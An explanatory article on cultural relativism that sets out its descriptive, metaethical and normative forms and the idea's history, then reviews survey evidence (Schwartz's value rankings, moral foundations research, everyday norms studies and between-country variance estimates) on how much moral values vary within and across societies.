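# Cultural relativism and how much moral values vary across societies

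## What cultural relativism claims and what counts as a moral difference

Cultural relativism refers to several claims about how morality depends on culture. All of them start from the observation that societies differ in what they consider right and wrong. Some societies have approved of polygamy, arranged marriage, severe punishment for blasphemy, or suicide as a requirement of honour, and others have condemned each of these. The claims differ in what they conclude from this.

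The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines descriptive relativism as the empirical claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and matter far more than the agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a society or some other group. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no further question of whether polygamy is simply wrong. Normative relativism is the claim that people should tolerate practices they reject, and not interfere with them, when reasoning cannot settle the disagreement. Anthropologists also use "cultural relativism" for the methodological rule that researchers should understand a custom in its own setting and describe it without moral judgment.

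Accepting one of these claims does not commit anyone to the rest. A person can think that societies disagree deeply and also that most of them are mistaken, just as societies have been mistaken about the shape of the earth. Metaethical relativism also does not lead directly to tolerance. The philosopher James Rachels, in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, a chapter of his textbook *The Elements of Moral Philosophy*, points out that a society's own code may be intolerant. If invading Poland was right by Nazi ideals, a relativist seems to have no ground for objecting. Rachels also gives the relativist's best answer, that a code holds only within its own society, so German soldiers came under Polish norms once they crossed the border.

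This section is mainly about the descriptive claim. Of the three moral claims, it is the one that observation can most directly support or undermine, and the usual arguments for metaethical relativism depend on it. Its strongest version denies that any value is common to all cultures. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* notes that hardly anyone defends this version. Rachels gives the standard argument against it. A group that did not look after its young would die out, communication would break down if nobody presumed that others were telling the truth, and people free to kill one another at will would retreat into smaller groups that forbade murder. The argument is good, but it establishes little. The rule against killing that it supports protects only the people one has to live beside, and it leaves the exceptions open. The weakest version of descriptive relativism,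 that not all cultures share the same moral outlook, is hardly worth disputing. The remaining question is how much moral values vary between these two extremes.

### How the idea arose

The oldest well-known illustration comes from the Greek historian Herodotus (*Histories* 3.38). Darius, king of Persia, asked some Greeks at his court what payment would persuade them to eat the bodies of their dead fathers. They answered that no sum would. He then asked some Callatians, an Indian people who did eat their dead fathers, what payment would persuade them to burn the bodies, as Greeks did. They cried out and begged him not to speak of it. Herodotus tells the story to show that the Persian king Cambyses must have been mad to mock other people's sacred customs, since everyone, given a free choice among all the customs in the world, would choose their own. He is describing people's attachment to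 their customs and does not say that the Greeks and the Callatians were both right.

Later writers who collected strange customs mostly drew sceptical conclusions from them. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek philosopher of the Roman period, listed differences in diet, dress, burial and sexual relations and concluded that we should suspend judgment about whether anything is good or bad by nature. Montaigne wrote in sixteenth-century France that "each man calls barbarism whatever is not his own practice". Relativism became a distinct position, with its own arguments, in the twentieth century. The American sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in *Folkways* (1906) that "right" can only mean conformity to local custom: "In the folkways, whatever is, is right." In the same years the social scientist Edward Westermarck defended both the descriptive and the metaethical claim, and did much to bring the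 subject to philosophers' attention.

Franz Boas, whose students shaped American anthropology, was the largest influence on cultural relativism. He argued against the common assumption among earlier anthropologists that European societies were superior to the ones they studied. His relativism was mainly a rule about how to study societies, but his students Ruth Benedict and Melville Herskovits extended it to ethics. In *Patterns of Culture* (1934), Benedict described three societies and held that their ends were incommensurable, meaning that nobody can judge one society's ends in another's terms.

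In 1947, while the United Nations was debating a declaration of universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association submitted a statement that values are relative to the culture they come from and that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". The statement mixes all the senses of relativism: a finding about diversity, a view about moral truth, and advice to the United Nations. Many members of the association disagreed with it, and more recently some anthropologists have campaigned for human rights.

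### Practices, judgments and values

Much of the evidence for descriptive relativism consists of reports about practices, which are what people in a society do, such as burning their dead. A judgment is what a society's members call right or wrong. People often fall short of their own judgments, so a common practice need not be an approved one. A value is the general aim or principle behind a judgment. In Herodotus's story, the groups' practices and judgments conflict, but their values may not. Each group is horrified at the thought of dishonouring a dead father, and they differ over what honours him.

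Rachels makes the same point with his best-known example, infanticide, which was common among the Inuit and related Arctic peoples in the early twentieth century. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met a woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. Parents were free to make this decision without stigma, and they killed girls more often than boys. To an outsider this looks like indifference to children.

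Rachels argues that Inuit families who killed some of their infants, most often girls, valued their children much as other peoples do, but that their surroundings forced choices on them which richer societies do not face. Food was scarce, and families had to keep moving to find it. A mother nursed each child for four years or longer, could carry only one baby in her parka while travelling, and had no birth control. Men hunted the group's food, and many died doing it. Rachels quotes an estimate that, if parents had spared the girls, an average local group would have had about one and a half times as many women as food-producing men. Families killed a child only as a last resort, after trying to give it up for adoption, and childless couples were glad to take one.

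The example shows that a strange practice need not reflect a strange value, but it does not quite prove that the values were the same. Scarcity explains why some infants could not live, though it is less clear that it explains the absence of stigma. Another people facing the same scarcity might have regarded every such death as a terrible wrong that hunger had forced on them. Perhaps the Inuit did feel this and the explorers missed it. Or perhaps the Inuit valued newborns less than older children, which would be a moral difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that critics of relativism have to show that a shared value is the best explanation of two different practices, not just a possible one.

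The amount of agreement also depends on how generally one describes the values. If courage means facing difficulty for the sake of some good, for example, then nearly everyone admires it, but warriors and pacifists will pick out very different acts as courageous. If it means facing death in battle, they will agree on which acts are courageous but disagree on whether to admire them. Any report on whether all societies value courage therefore needs to include the definition used.

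Some philosophers have doubted that very deep moral disagreement is possible. Donald Davidson, an American philosopher of language, argued that a translator has to assume broad agreement with the people whose words she is translating. If they seemed to hold endless false beliefs about trees, the word she had translated as "tree" would probably mean something else. Davidson and others extend this to moral words, arguing that if a people seemed to call everything we consider bad "good", we would have mistranslated them. One reply is that "good" may be less like "tree" than like "amusing", a word we can translate without assuming that other people laugh at the same jokes. Even if Davidson was right, his argument may apply only to the most basic evaluations, which would still allow for the disagreements that anthropologists report.

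### Five ways for moral codes to differ

When two societies judge the same act differently, the source of the difference may lie in any of several places.

- They may hold different values. One people may treat ritual purity as a serious moral matter where another sees only manners or hygiene.
- They may hold the same values and rank them differently. The philosopher David Wong thinks this is common. It produces what he calls moral ambivalence, in which people reject someone's moral view and still recognise it as a reasonable one, usually because the other person has put shared values in a different order.
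- They may differ in the scope of moral concern, that is, in which beings a code counts and how fully it counts them. Two peoples may both forbid killing and theft, one of them towards everybody and the other only towards members of the tribe.
- They may apply the same value to different factual beliefs. Rachels imagines a hungry people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into animals, so that a cow may be somebody's grandmother. Nobody on either side is in favour of eating grandmothers.
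- They may apply the same value in different circumstances, as Rachels believes the Inuit did.

The meaning an act has for those involved can change what the act is. The psychologist Karl Duncker discussed Arctic peoples who generally approved of a son killing an aged parent to spare the parent suffering. Duncker held that this is a different act from killing a parent in a society that would call it murder, because it means something different to those involved. Two peoples who judge the two acts differently therefore need not disagree.

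Philosophers call a moral disagreement fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. A difference in circumstances is not a fundamental disagreement, and a dispute that rests only on factual beliefs would end once those beliefs were corrected. A difference in values or in how they are ranked might well remain, though how many real disputes would remain is debated.

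Differences over whom a moral rule protects are hard to classify. If two societies both forbid killing people but protect different groups, one can say that they share a rule and differ merely over its scope. One can also say, with at least as much reason, that whom the rule protects is the most important moral question there is, and that sharing the rule does little for the people it excludes. Scope also mixes with factual belief, because people who exclude a group often say false things about its members. Some of them would drop the exclusion if they learned the truth, but others may have adopted the belief because it suited them.

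### What "strongly correlated" can mean

People in these debates often ask whether moral values are strongly correlated across humanity. The question can mean at least three things.

Asking how much moral values vary can mean asking whether societies rank values alike. Researchers can ask people in many countries how important each value on a list is to them, average the answers within each country, and compare the resulting rankings. A high correlation shows broad similarity, but it can hide an important difference. For example, two societies might rank five values in the same order except that the top two are swapped. Spearman's coefficient, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Here it is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24), or 0.9, which most people would call very strong. Yet if the top two values are loyalty to kin and honesty towards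 everyone, the two societies may reach opposite judgments about lying in court to help a cousin.

One way to measure moral difference between societies is to ask whether members of the same society resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. This is captured by the between-society share of variance, which is the variation between societies divided by the total variation among individuals. If the share is 1, everyone in a society thinks alike. If it is 0, knowing where people live tells you nothing about their values. With a share of 0.1, the average squared difference between two members of the same society is still 90% of what it would be for two people from different societies. A strong correlation among members of the same society favours relativism, whereas a strong correlation between different societies' rankings of values counts against it. Two people who disagree about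 whether human values are "correlated" may therefore be answering different questions.

In *Why I'm Not a Moral Relativist* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel finds more moral diversity within ancient China and within the United States than between them. The Confucians asked for more respect towards parents and elders than most Americans do, and put more weight on ritual. But other Chinese thinkers, including Mozi and Zhuangzi, attacked them on these points, and Americans include both libertarians and fundamentalists. Schwitzgebel's comparison is an impression drawn from texts rather than a measurement, but it shows a weakness in many comparisons between cultures. Anyone who reports what "the Chinese" believed has to choose whose opinions to count as representative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the main objections to simple forms of descriptive relativism,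 because the researcher has to treat some members of a culture as its authorities and ignore its internal disagreements and changes. Variety within cultures does not make relativism false. It may just mean that moral disagreement is everywhere and that national borders are a poor guide to it.

Finally, the question may be whether values group together in the same way everywhere. In one country, people who care about obedience may also tend to care about sexual purity, while in another the two are unrelated. Moral foundations theory, an influential proposal in psychology, assumes that a small set of moral concerns exists everywhere with different weights. It puts care and fairness in one group, and loyalty, authority and purity in another. ProSocial World's *Do Universal Moral Intuitions Shape and Constrain Culturally Prevalent Moral Norms* summarises the theory as associating care and fairness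 with Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and more group-minded and authoritarian values with traditional ones. That summary assumes the grouping and adds a claim about ranking, which is a separate matter. People who value loyalty might also tend to value authority in every country, even if one country ranks both values highest and another ranks them lowest.

### Why Sparta, the Aztecs and the American South

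Statistics of this kind rarely settle the matter for people who have a particular society in mind. Three examples recur: Sparta, which held a neighbouring population in bondage and raised its boys for war; the Aztecs, who killed people in public rituals; and the slaveholding American South. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Be An Asch-Hole* (2014), for instance, imagines bringing Southerners from the early 1800s into the present and telling them that almost everyone now thinks slavery is wrong. These societies are useful tests because law, religion or respectable opinion supported the practices. Murder alone is weak evidence of a society's values because it happens in every society, whereas an institution that priests, magistrates and parents upheld for generations is much stronger evidence.

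The cases also seem to involve different parts of a moral code. Sparta seems to have had an unusual ranking of values, putting the city before the person. Aztec sacrifice may have depended on beliefs about what the gods required. American slavery raises the question of scope, or whom the moral code protects, more sharply than any other example. These are first impressions, and the historical record may not support them.

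Extreme cases such as Sparta and the Aztecs cannot show how common unusual moral values are, because people remember these societies for standing out. The travellers and conquerors who described such societies also had their own reasons to dwell on what shocked them. Learning what is typical requires studying societies that were not chosen for being odd. Extreme cases still have two legitimate uses. One real exception is enough to refute the claim that every society holds a particular value. And if even societies picked for their strangeness turn out to share most of their values with other societies, that is stronger evidence of agreement than ordinary cases could give.

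## Whether countries rank and group values in the same way

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz listed ten types of value, and researchers have since tested his list in more than sixty countries. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance, and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. This definition includes nonmoral goals such as wealth and excitement as well as honesty and justice. Schwartz reasoned that people everywhere have to satisfy bodily needs, coordinate with one another and keep their groups going, and he derived the ten types from these requirements. The table lists the types with their average importance in 13 countries, as reported in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001).

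| Value | Goal | Typical items | Average rating | Spread between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one often deals with | helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | freedom, creativity | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | equality, social justice | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | Safety and stability | family security, social order | 4.38 | 0.42 |
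| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that upset others or break norms | politeness, obedience | 4.19 | 0.47 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | ambitious, capable | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | a varied life | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | Acceptance of the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble | 2.85 | 0.55 |
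| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | authority, wealth | 2.35 | 0.41 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the country averages, which measures how far a typical country lies from the overall average.

Respondents rate 56 or 57 values as guiding principles in their own lives, on a scale from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). A person's score for benevolence is the average of their ratings for being helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. People in some countries rate everything higher, so Schwartz and Bardi shift each sample's ratings to centre on 4. They also leave out eleven items, including "a spiritual life", "true friendship" and "meaning in life", because these do not mean the same thing in every culture. A fair comparison requires leaving such items out, but this removes some values on which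 cultures might have differed. Researchers in 18 countries also added local values that they thought the list lacked, and these fitted into the existing types.

Schwartz also arranges the ten types in a circle. Adjacent values serve compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Universalism and benevolence, which concern other people's interests, lie opposite power and achievement, which concern one's own. Self-direction and stimulation lie opposite security, conformity and tradition. The circle is meant to show which values go together among the members of a population. If it is right, a person who cares more about obedience than her neighbours will probably also care more about tradition, and less about a varied life.

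Researchers test the circle by correlating the items within a single sample and plotting them on a map, with items whose ratings rise and fall together placed close to each other. Schwartz and Bardi found a clear structure in all 13 national samples and in all but six of 110 others. *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a summary of this research by the data company Resonate, reports that the two oppositions appear almost everywhere in representative samples from 37 countries. Countries that share this structure may still rank the values differently, so the ranking has to be tested separately.

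### The shared ranking

Schwartz and Bardi used three sets of data from 1988 to 1998: 13 samples that were at least roughly representative of a country or region, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 college students in 54. All three produced nearly the same order of values. Benevolence came first and power last in all three, with self-direction and universalism just behind benevolence, and tradition and stimulation just ahead of power. The biggest difference was that achievement placed higher among students, at fourth.

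An average can hide disagreement, so Schwartz and Bardi also compared each country with the average of all the others in its set. They used Pearson's correlation, which, unlike Spearman's, uses the ratings themselves rather than their ranks. The median correlation was .92 for the national samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. Of the 123 correlations they list, 102 are at least .80, which is where their often-quoted figure of 83% comes from.

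The main exception is sub-Saharan Africa. In every black African sample, the average respondent rated conformity highest and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. Among Ugandan students, the correlation with the world average was only .57. Some of this is probably noise, because several of the ten value types could not be clearly separated in a few samples, including ones from Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda. But noise would make countries differ from the average in different ways, and the African countries agreed closely with one another, with average correlations of .92 among teachers and .94 among students. They therefore seem to share a second ranking of values.

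The 13 national samples, which Schwartz and Bardi treat as their best evidence, provide no evidence about this exception. The only African sample consists of employed white South Africans in one town, and its correlation of .97 is the highest of all. The Chinese sample consists of Shanghai factory workers, and there is no Indian sample. For most poor countries, the evidence comes entirely from teachers and students.

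Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by what groups need to function. Groups fall apart without cooperation among people who live closely together, so parents and teachers put benevolence first. They encourage self-direction because groups need people to solve problems and invent things, and they discourage the pursuit of power because it often harms others. Morality-as-cooperation, a theory developed separately, starts from a similar idea. For the African samples, Schwartz and Bardi point to households that averaged more than ten people, often with several generations and the children of different mothers. Such households need strict rules, and their children have little privacy in which to develop a taste for independence. Schwartz and Bardi offer both explanations as conjecture. If they are right, the usual ranking depends on common living conditions, and a society with very different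 conditions might not share it.

### What a correlation of .9 leaves out

Two countries can have highly correlated values and still differ on every value. The following ratings are invented.

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World average | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Country A | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Country B | 4.6 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

The value ratings of countries A and B correlate at about .94 with each other and at over .98 with the world average. But A rates benevolence and tradition above the world average and self-direction and power below it, while B does the opposite. If the world average is subtracted from each country's ratings, the correlation between them becomes −1. The .94 correlation is so high because both countries rate the top two values about two points above the bottom two, and a gap of that size affects the correlation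 far more than differences of a few tenths of a point.

In real samples too, the same correlation with the average can hide different priorities. Singaporean teachers correlate at .89 with the average for teachers, and American students correlate at .89 with the average for students. The Singaporeans rated tradition 0.56, security 0.46 and conformity 0.39 above the teachers' average, and self-direction 0.48 below it. The Americans rated hedonism 0.70 and achievement 0.52 above the students' average, and they ranked universalism, the value that covers strangers, seventh instead of third. Schwartz and Bardi describe the Singaporeans as very conservative and the Americans as unusually self-oriented.

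In the table of ten values, benevolence averages more than two points above power, and no country in the set differs enough from the average to easily reverse that order. But the top five values lie within about half a point of each other, and country averages for security and conformity typically vary by almost that much. The surveys therefore give good evidence that people nearly everywhere say they care more about being helpful and honest than about dominating others. They give much weaker evidence about whether obedience or independence matters more, a question that parents, priests and reformers have argued about more often.

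Benevolence also concerns only the people one deals with often. People in a country could rank it first, and their ranking of values could correlate well with those of other countries, while they cared very little about foreigners or a despised minority. Universalism comes closer to measuring how widely people extend moral concern, but a rating of "equality" doesn't show whom the respondent had in mind.

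### Whether the ratings reflect real values

People filling in a questionnaire may give the answers they think are respectable. Few would like to say that "social power" guides their lives, or that "a world at peace" doesn't matter to them. Schwartz and Bardi reply that in Finland and Israel, people with a stronger tendency to present themselves favourably did not rate values as more important. They add that in many countries, ratings on this questionnaire predict behaviour, including voting, delinquency and the choice of a medical specialty.

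These replies work better for differences between individuals than for the common ranking. Suppose everybody exaggerates the importance of universalism by one point. Those who rate it highest may still be the ones who vote for generous policies, so the ratings would still predict votes, but universalism would rank too high in every country. This matters less for the debate about relativism, because if people all over the world exaggerate the same virtues, they at least share ideals. Their agreement leaves open how they act when following those ideals requires sacrifice.

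The ranking could also depend on which items were on the list. To check this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split the items for each value into two shorter questionnaires, repeating the split twenty times. Results from the two halves correlated at .82 on average, after a correction for their length. In another test, with 200 Israeli students, results from a very different questionnaire correlated at .95 with those from the original. The .82 correlation is fairly high, but lower than the correlation between a typical country and the world average. The top and bottom of the ranking probably don't depend on the choice of items, but small differences in the middle may.

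The reliance on teachers and students is a more serious problem. They have spent longer in school than most people in their countries, and schools may teach similar values everywhere. The close match with the national samples partly answers this concern. But French teachers correlate at only .74 with other teachers, while the French national sample correlates at .90 with other national samples, so members of one profession can represent a country poorly. Schwartz and Bardi also accept that rating abstract values on a numerical scale does not suit some of the world's population. We therefore learn least from the survey about people with little schooling, who include most members of small-scale societies and nearly everyone who lived before the nineteenth century.

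### The same value and different acts

Even a perfectly accurate ranking of people's values would not show how they act on them. Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues (2017), in *Value Instantiations*, call a concrete example of an abstract value a "value instantiation". Researchers at Cardiff University illustrate this with freedom, which English speakers refer to in "free speech", "free market" and "free love". Three people might all rate freedom a 7, each with a different one of these in mind, and disagree about laws that affect it.

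Hanel, Maio and colleagues, in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, tested whether students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom differ more in the behaviours they see as examples of a value than in the importance they give to the values. In the first study, 630 participants described behaviours that exemplify particular values. The countries differed in several meaningful ways, although answers also varied a great deal within each country. In the second study, 677 participants were able to match behaviours to the values behind them, even when only people from another country had thought of the behaviour. *Human values and value instantiations*, on related research, likewise reports that examples vary more within countries than between them. For the abstract values themselves, it reports an average similarity of over 90% between pairs of groups, such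 as people with more and less education.

The matching result is good evidence that the words mean much the same thing in the three countries. If "family security" meant one thing in Brazil and another in India, Indians could not have recognised Brazilian examples of it. But recognising an example is easier than approving of it. A father who forbids his daughter to marry outside their religion may say that he is protecting the family. An outsider may see which value he has in mind and still think he is wronging her. The experiments also dealt with typical behaviours, and the practices that divide societies may be ones that few people would list as typical. So the objection still partly holds. Societies can share concepts and rank them alike yet disagree seriously over particular acts, and a survey of values cannot show how much they disagree.

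### How moral concerns group

Schwartz's circle suggests that values in general group together in much the same way everywhere. Moral foundations theory makes a more specific claim about moral concerns, and the evidence for part of it is weaker.

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 with five concerns, or foundations. Haidt and his colleagues call care and fairness "individualizing" because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. They call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because these hold groups together. The division fits American politics well, as liberals in the United States score slightly higher on care and fairness and conservatives score higher on the other three.

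In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues tested the theory outside the West. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They replaced the fairness foundation with equality, the intuition that people should get the same, and proportionality, the intuition that people should get what they have earned. These seem to be separate concerns, since their average correlation within countries was only .21. Respondents to the new questionnaire rate how well 36 statements, such as "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon", describe them on a scale from 1 to 5. The project drew on 25 populations, and the main comparison covers 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 200 in each, with a planned mix of ages, sexes and political views.

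Purity varied most across countries, with national averages from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt and a standard deviation of 0.54. The standard deviation was 0.40 for loyalty and about 0.3 for each of the other four foundations. The purity statements deal largely with sexual modesty and sacredness, and answers to them were strongly related to religion. Muslims averaged 3.94, Christians 3.21 and people without a religion 2.45. Care ranked first or second among the six foundations in all 19 countries except Mexico and Peru. The lowest-scoring foundation in every country was either purity or equality. The equality statements are demanding, such as the claim that the world would be better if everyone earned the same.

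These results do not fit the idea, repeated in ProSocial World's summary of the theory, that care and fairness are especially Western values. Atari and colleagues had a measure of cultural distance from the United States for 14 of the countries. Greater distance was correlated with higher scores on all six foundations, weakly for care (.16) and more strongly for purity (.43). People in less Western countries reported more concern for loyalty and purity, and no less concern for suffering.

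### Whether the questionnaire measures the same thing everywhere

Comparisons of values across countries all assume what psychologists call measurement invariance, which means that people with the same real level of concern give the same answers to a questionnaire wherever they live. This requires three things. First, the same statements have to belong together in each country, just as two kitchen scales both have to measure weight. Second, a given difference in concern has to change the ratings of each statement by the same amount in each country, just as an extra kilogram has to move both needles equally far. Otherwise nobody can compare differences. Third, people with equal concern have to give the same average rating in each country, just as both needles have to start from the same zero. Otherwise nobody can say that one country is more concerned than another.

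A questionnaire statement may not measure the same value in every country. While developing the questionnaire, Atari and colleagues asked people in the United States, India and Iran whether respect for authority is among the most important values to teach children. Americans averaged 3.13, Indians 3.87 and Iranians 2.13. Yet Iranians agreed almost as strongly as Indians that chastity is an important virtue, averaging 3.60 against 3.65. These Iranians may have disliked authority of every kind, or the word "authority" may have made them think of their government, while Americans thought of teachers and the police. There were also only 100 Iranians, recruited through social media, so they may not have been typical of their country.

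Atari and colleagues tested whether the questionnaire works the same way in all 19 countries by counting how often the link between a statement and its foundation differed in some country. They treat up to 25% as acceptable, and five foundations stayed within that limit. For purity, 39.5% of the intercepts differed, meaning that people with the same level of concern for purity would be expected to rate a statement differently depending on their country. The statement that the body is like a temple with something sacred inside varied most. Purity, which shows the largest differences between countries, is therefore also the foundation that the questionnaire compares least reliably. The gap between Ireland and Egypt is too wide to dismiss for this reason, but its exact size means little.

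A test of invariance also cannot detect a habit of answering that affects every statement equally. Japan had the lowest average on every foundation except purity. It seems more likely that Japanese respondents avoid the top of the scale than that they care less about morality than everyone else. Schwartz and Bardi shifted each country's ratings to a common centre, but Atari and colleagues did not, so the order of the foundations within a country is safer evidence than the raw differences between countries.

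Researchers disagree about how well the older five-foundation questionnaire works across countries. Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, tested a short version in 30 societies and found the same five factors in Western and non-Western ones. Iurino and Saucier studied 27 countries and found that the short version did not support meaningful comparisons between them. Atari and colleagues object to sorting societies into only two groups, Western and other, as Doğruyol and colleagues did. The "other" group combines very different societies, which can hide the differences among them.

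### Why the two-group division failed

The same five or six separate moral foundations could exist in every society but not form the same two groups. Atari and colleagues drew a network of the foundations for each country and used an algorithm to look for these groups as clusters. In each network, a line joins two foundations if people who score high on one tend to score high on the other, after controlling for the remaining four.

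In the American sample, care and equality formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed another. In 16 of the 19 other countries, all six values formed a single cluster. Ireland and New Zealand had the same two clusters as the United States. Peru also had two, but one contained equality and purity and the other contained the remaining values. The division into individualizing and binding values therefore seems to describe the United States and a few countries like it, and researchers cannot assume it applies elsewhere.

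In most of these countries, a person who cares more than average about purity also tends to care more than average about suffering, but in the United States the two are only weakly related. The networks therefore show a difference in how moral concerns are linked. They do not establish Atari's broader claim, quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), that "the nature of morality might vary from one culture to another", because people in both places may still recognise all six concerns as moral.

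The single cluster may also come partly from the form of the questions. Agreeing with a statement on this questionnaire always means expressing more moral concern. People who tend to agree with any statement, or who take every kind of morality very seriously, will therefore score high on all six foundations, which makes the foundations cluster together. A questionnaire that made people choose between concerns might produce a different result.

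### One dimension behind everyday norms

Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, used a questionnaire of that kind. They argue that a single dimension predicts much of how societies differ. They call it individualistic morality, the priority people give to individualizing over binding concerns, and measure it with nine dilemmas. In one, respondents judge what is right when someone must either cause a person pain or be disloyal to their kin.

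The researchers surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, and their main results use the 17,288 people in 71 societies whose data arrived by a preset deadline. Participants used a six-point scale to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours are in each of ten situations, giving 150 combinations such as laughing in a library, flirting at a funeral or eating on a bus. Smaller groups said whether someone who disapproved of each combination would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense.

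Societies largely agreed about when a behavior was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. Eriksson and colleagues divided the societies into a more and a less individualistic half and compared their answers across 150 combinations of behavior and situation, such as singing in a job interview. The two halves' answers correlated at .96 for vulgarity, .92 for inconsiderateness and .88 for lack of sense. Norms also varied far more between situations than between societies.

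The remaining differences were related to how individualistic each society's morality was. Scores for individualistic morality ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden and accounted for 57% of the variation between societies in overall permissiveness. Each additional point went with ratings about 0.28 higher on the six-point scale, so the model predicts a gap of roughly 0.9 between the two extremes. More individualistic societies were also especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour and relatively strict about inconsiderate behaviour. These further effects were small but survived controls for national income and for geographical and linguistic closeness. On this evidence, societies see the same things wrong with a given act but rank them somewhat differently. The evidence mostly concerns manners, however, and agreement about acts such as cursing at a funeral may not extend to grave wrongs such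 as slavery or human sacrifice.

Eriksson et al. and Atari et al. can both be right. Atari et al. built their networks by comparing individuals within a country, while Eriksson et al. based their dimension on the averages of whole societies, and a pattern at one level need not appear at the other. Within a country, the people who care most about purity may also care most about suffering. Yet when people in that country have to choose between loyalty to kin and sparing someone pain, they may choose loyalty more often than people in other countries do.

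Forcing a choice also has a drawback. Every dilemma sets one kind of concern against the other, so the answers have to fall along the line the researchers drew. The best evidence for the scores is that they predict attitudes the dilemmas don't cover, correlating at .90 across societies with acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. The study used convenience samples, with students making up at least half, and some dilemmas worked differently in different societies, so full measurement invariance is lacking here too. A society's exact place on the scale is therefore uncertain, although the samples' religious belief and attitudes on these issues match those in representative surveys fairly well.

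The dimension did less well at predicting change. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those another team had collected in 2000–2003, using the 22 societies for which they had both sets. They expected a shift towards individualistic morality and, as predicted, norms had become slightly more permissive overall and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. Crying had become more accepted in all 22 societies, and arguing and flirting less accepted in most. But norms had also become stricter about vulgar behaviour, the opposite of what they had predicted. The researchers suggest that people may now see vulgarity as harmful because it offends others. That is possible, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result, and it blurs the line between purity and care on which the dimension depends.

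## How much moral variation lies between societies and how much within them

National averages do not show how much people in the same country disagree with one another. To compare that disagreement with the differences between countries, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the usual measure of the between-society share of variance:

ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

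The variance between countries measures how far national averages lie from the overall average, and the variance within countries measures how far individuals lie from their own country's average. If the first is 1 and the second is 9, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. It is called a correlation because it is also the expected correlation between the answers of two people picked at random from the same country.

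### What the surveys find

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines people's values. They used three datasets that measured values in different ways. One covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others covered representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries and 84,887 people in 62 countries. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. For a value to define a culture, people in a country must agree with one another about it and differ from outsiders, and only conformity looked like a good candidate.

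Surveys can also hide real differences between countries. When asked how important obedience is to them, people may compare themselves with their neighbours. If they do this in both a strict country and a lax one, the typical person in each will give a middling answer. Fischer and Schwartz considered this effect and national habits in using rating scales, and ruled out both as explanations of their results.

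Estimates of culture's share of the variance have run from about 2% to 36%. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, argue that the share depends on the subject. They calculated the share of variance that lies between countries (the ICC) for 243 questions in the World Values Survey, an international poll, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They had 20 people sort the questions by subject. On average, country accounted for 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% each for migration and corruption, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology. The average was below 10% for the qualities that people want children to learn, and country made very little difference to how important people consider their family.

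Even for sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variance lies within countries. But the shares that lie between countries are large by the standards of psychology. *Personality traits across countries* reports that country explains an average of 1.8% of the variance in personality traits. The figure for corruption should be considered separately, because many of those questions ask how common corruption is. People in countries with honest and dishonest officials should answer them differently, even if they condemn bribery equally.

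Earlier research found much the same order. Palikot and colleagues cite studies in which religion varied most between countries. Country differences accounted for about 25% to 40% of the variation in religion, including about 25% for the importance of being "devout" in Fischer and Schwartz's data. Palikot and colleagues also cite several studies in which social norms and attitudes varied more between countries than values did. However, the ranking of subjects depends somewhat on which countries researchers include. When Palikot and colleagues added a large European survey, the new country shares correlated at only .60 with the original ones.

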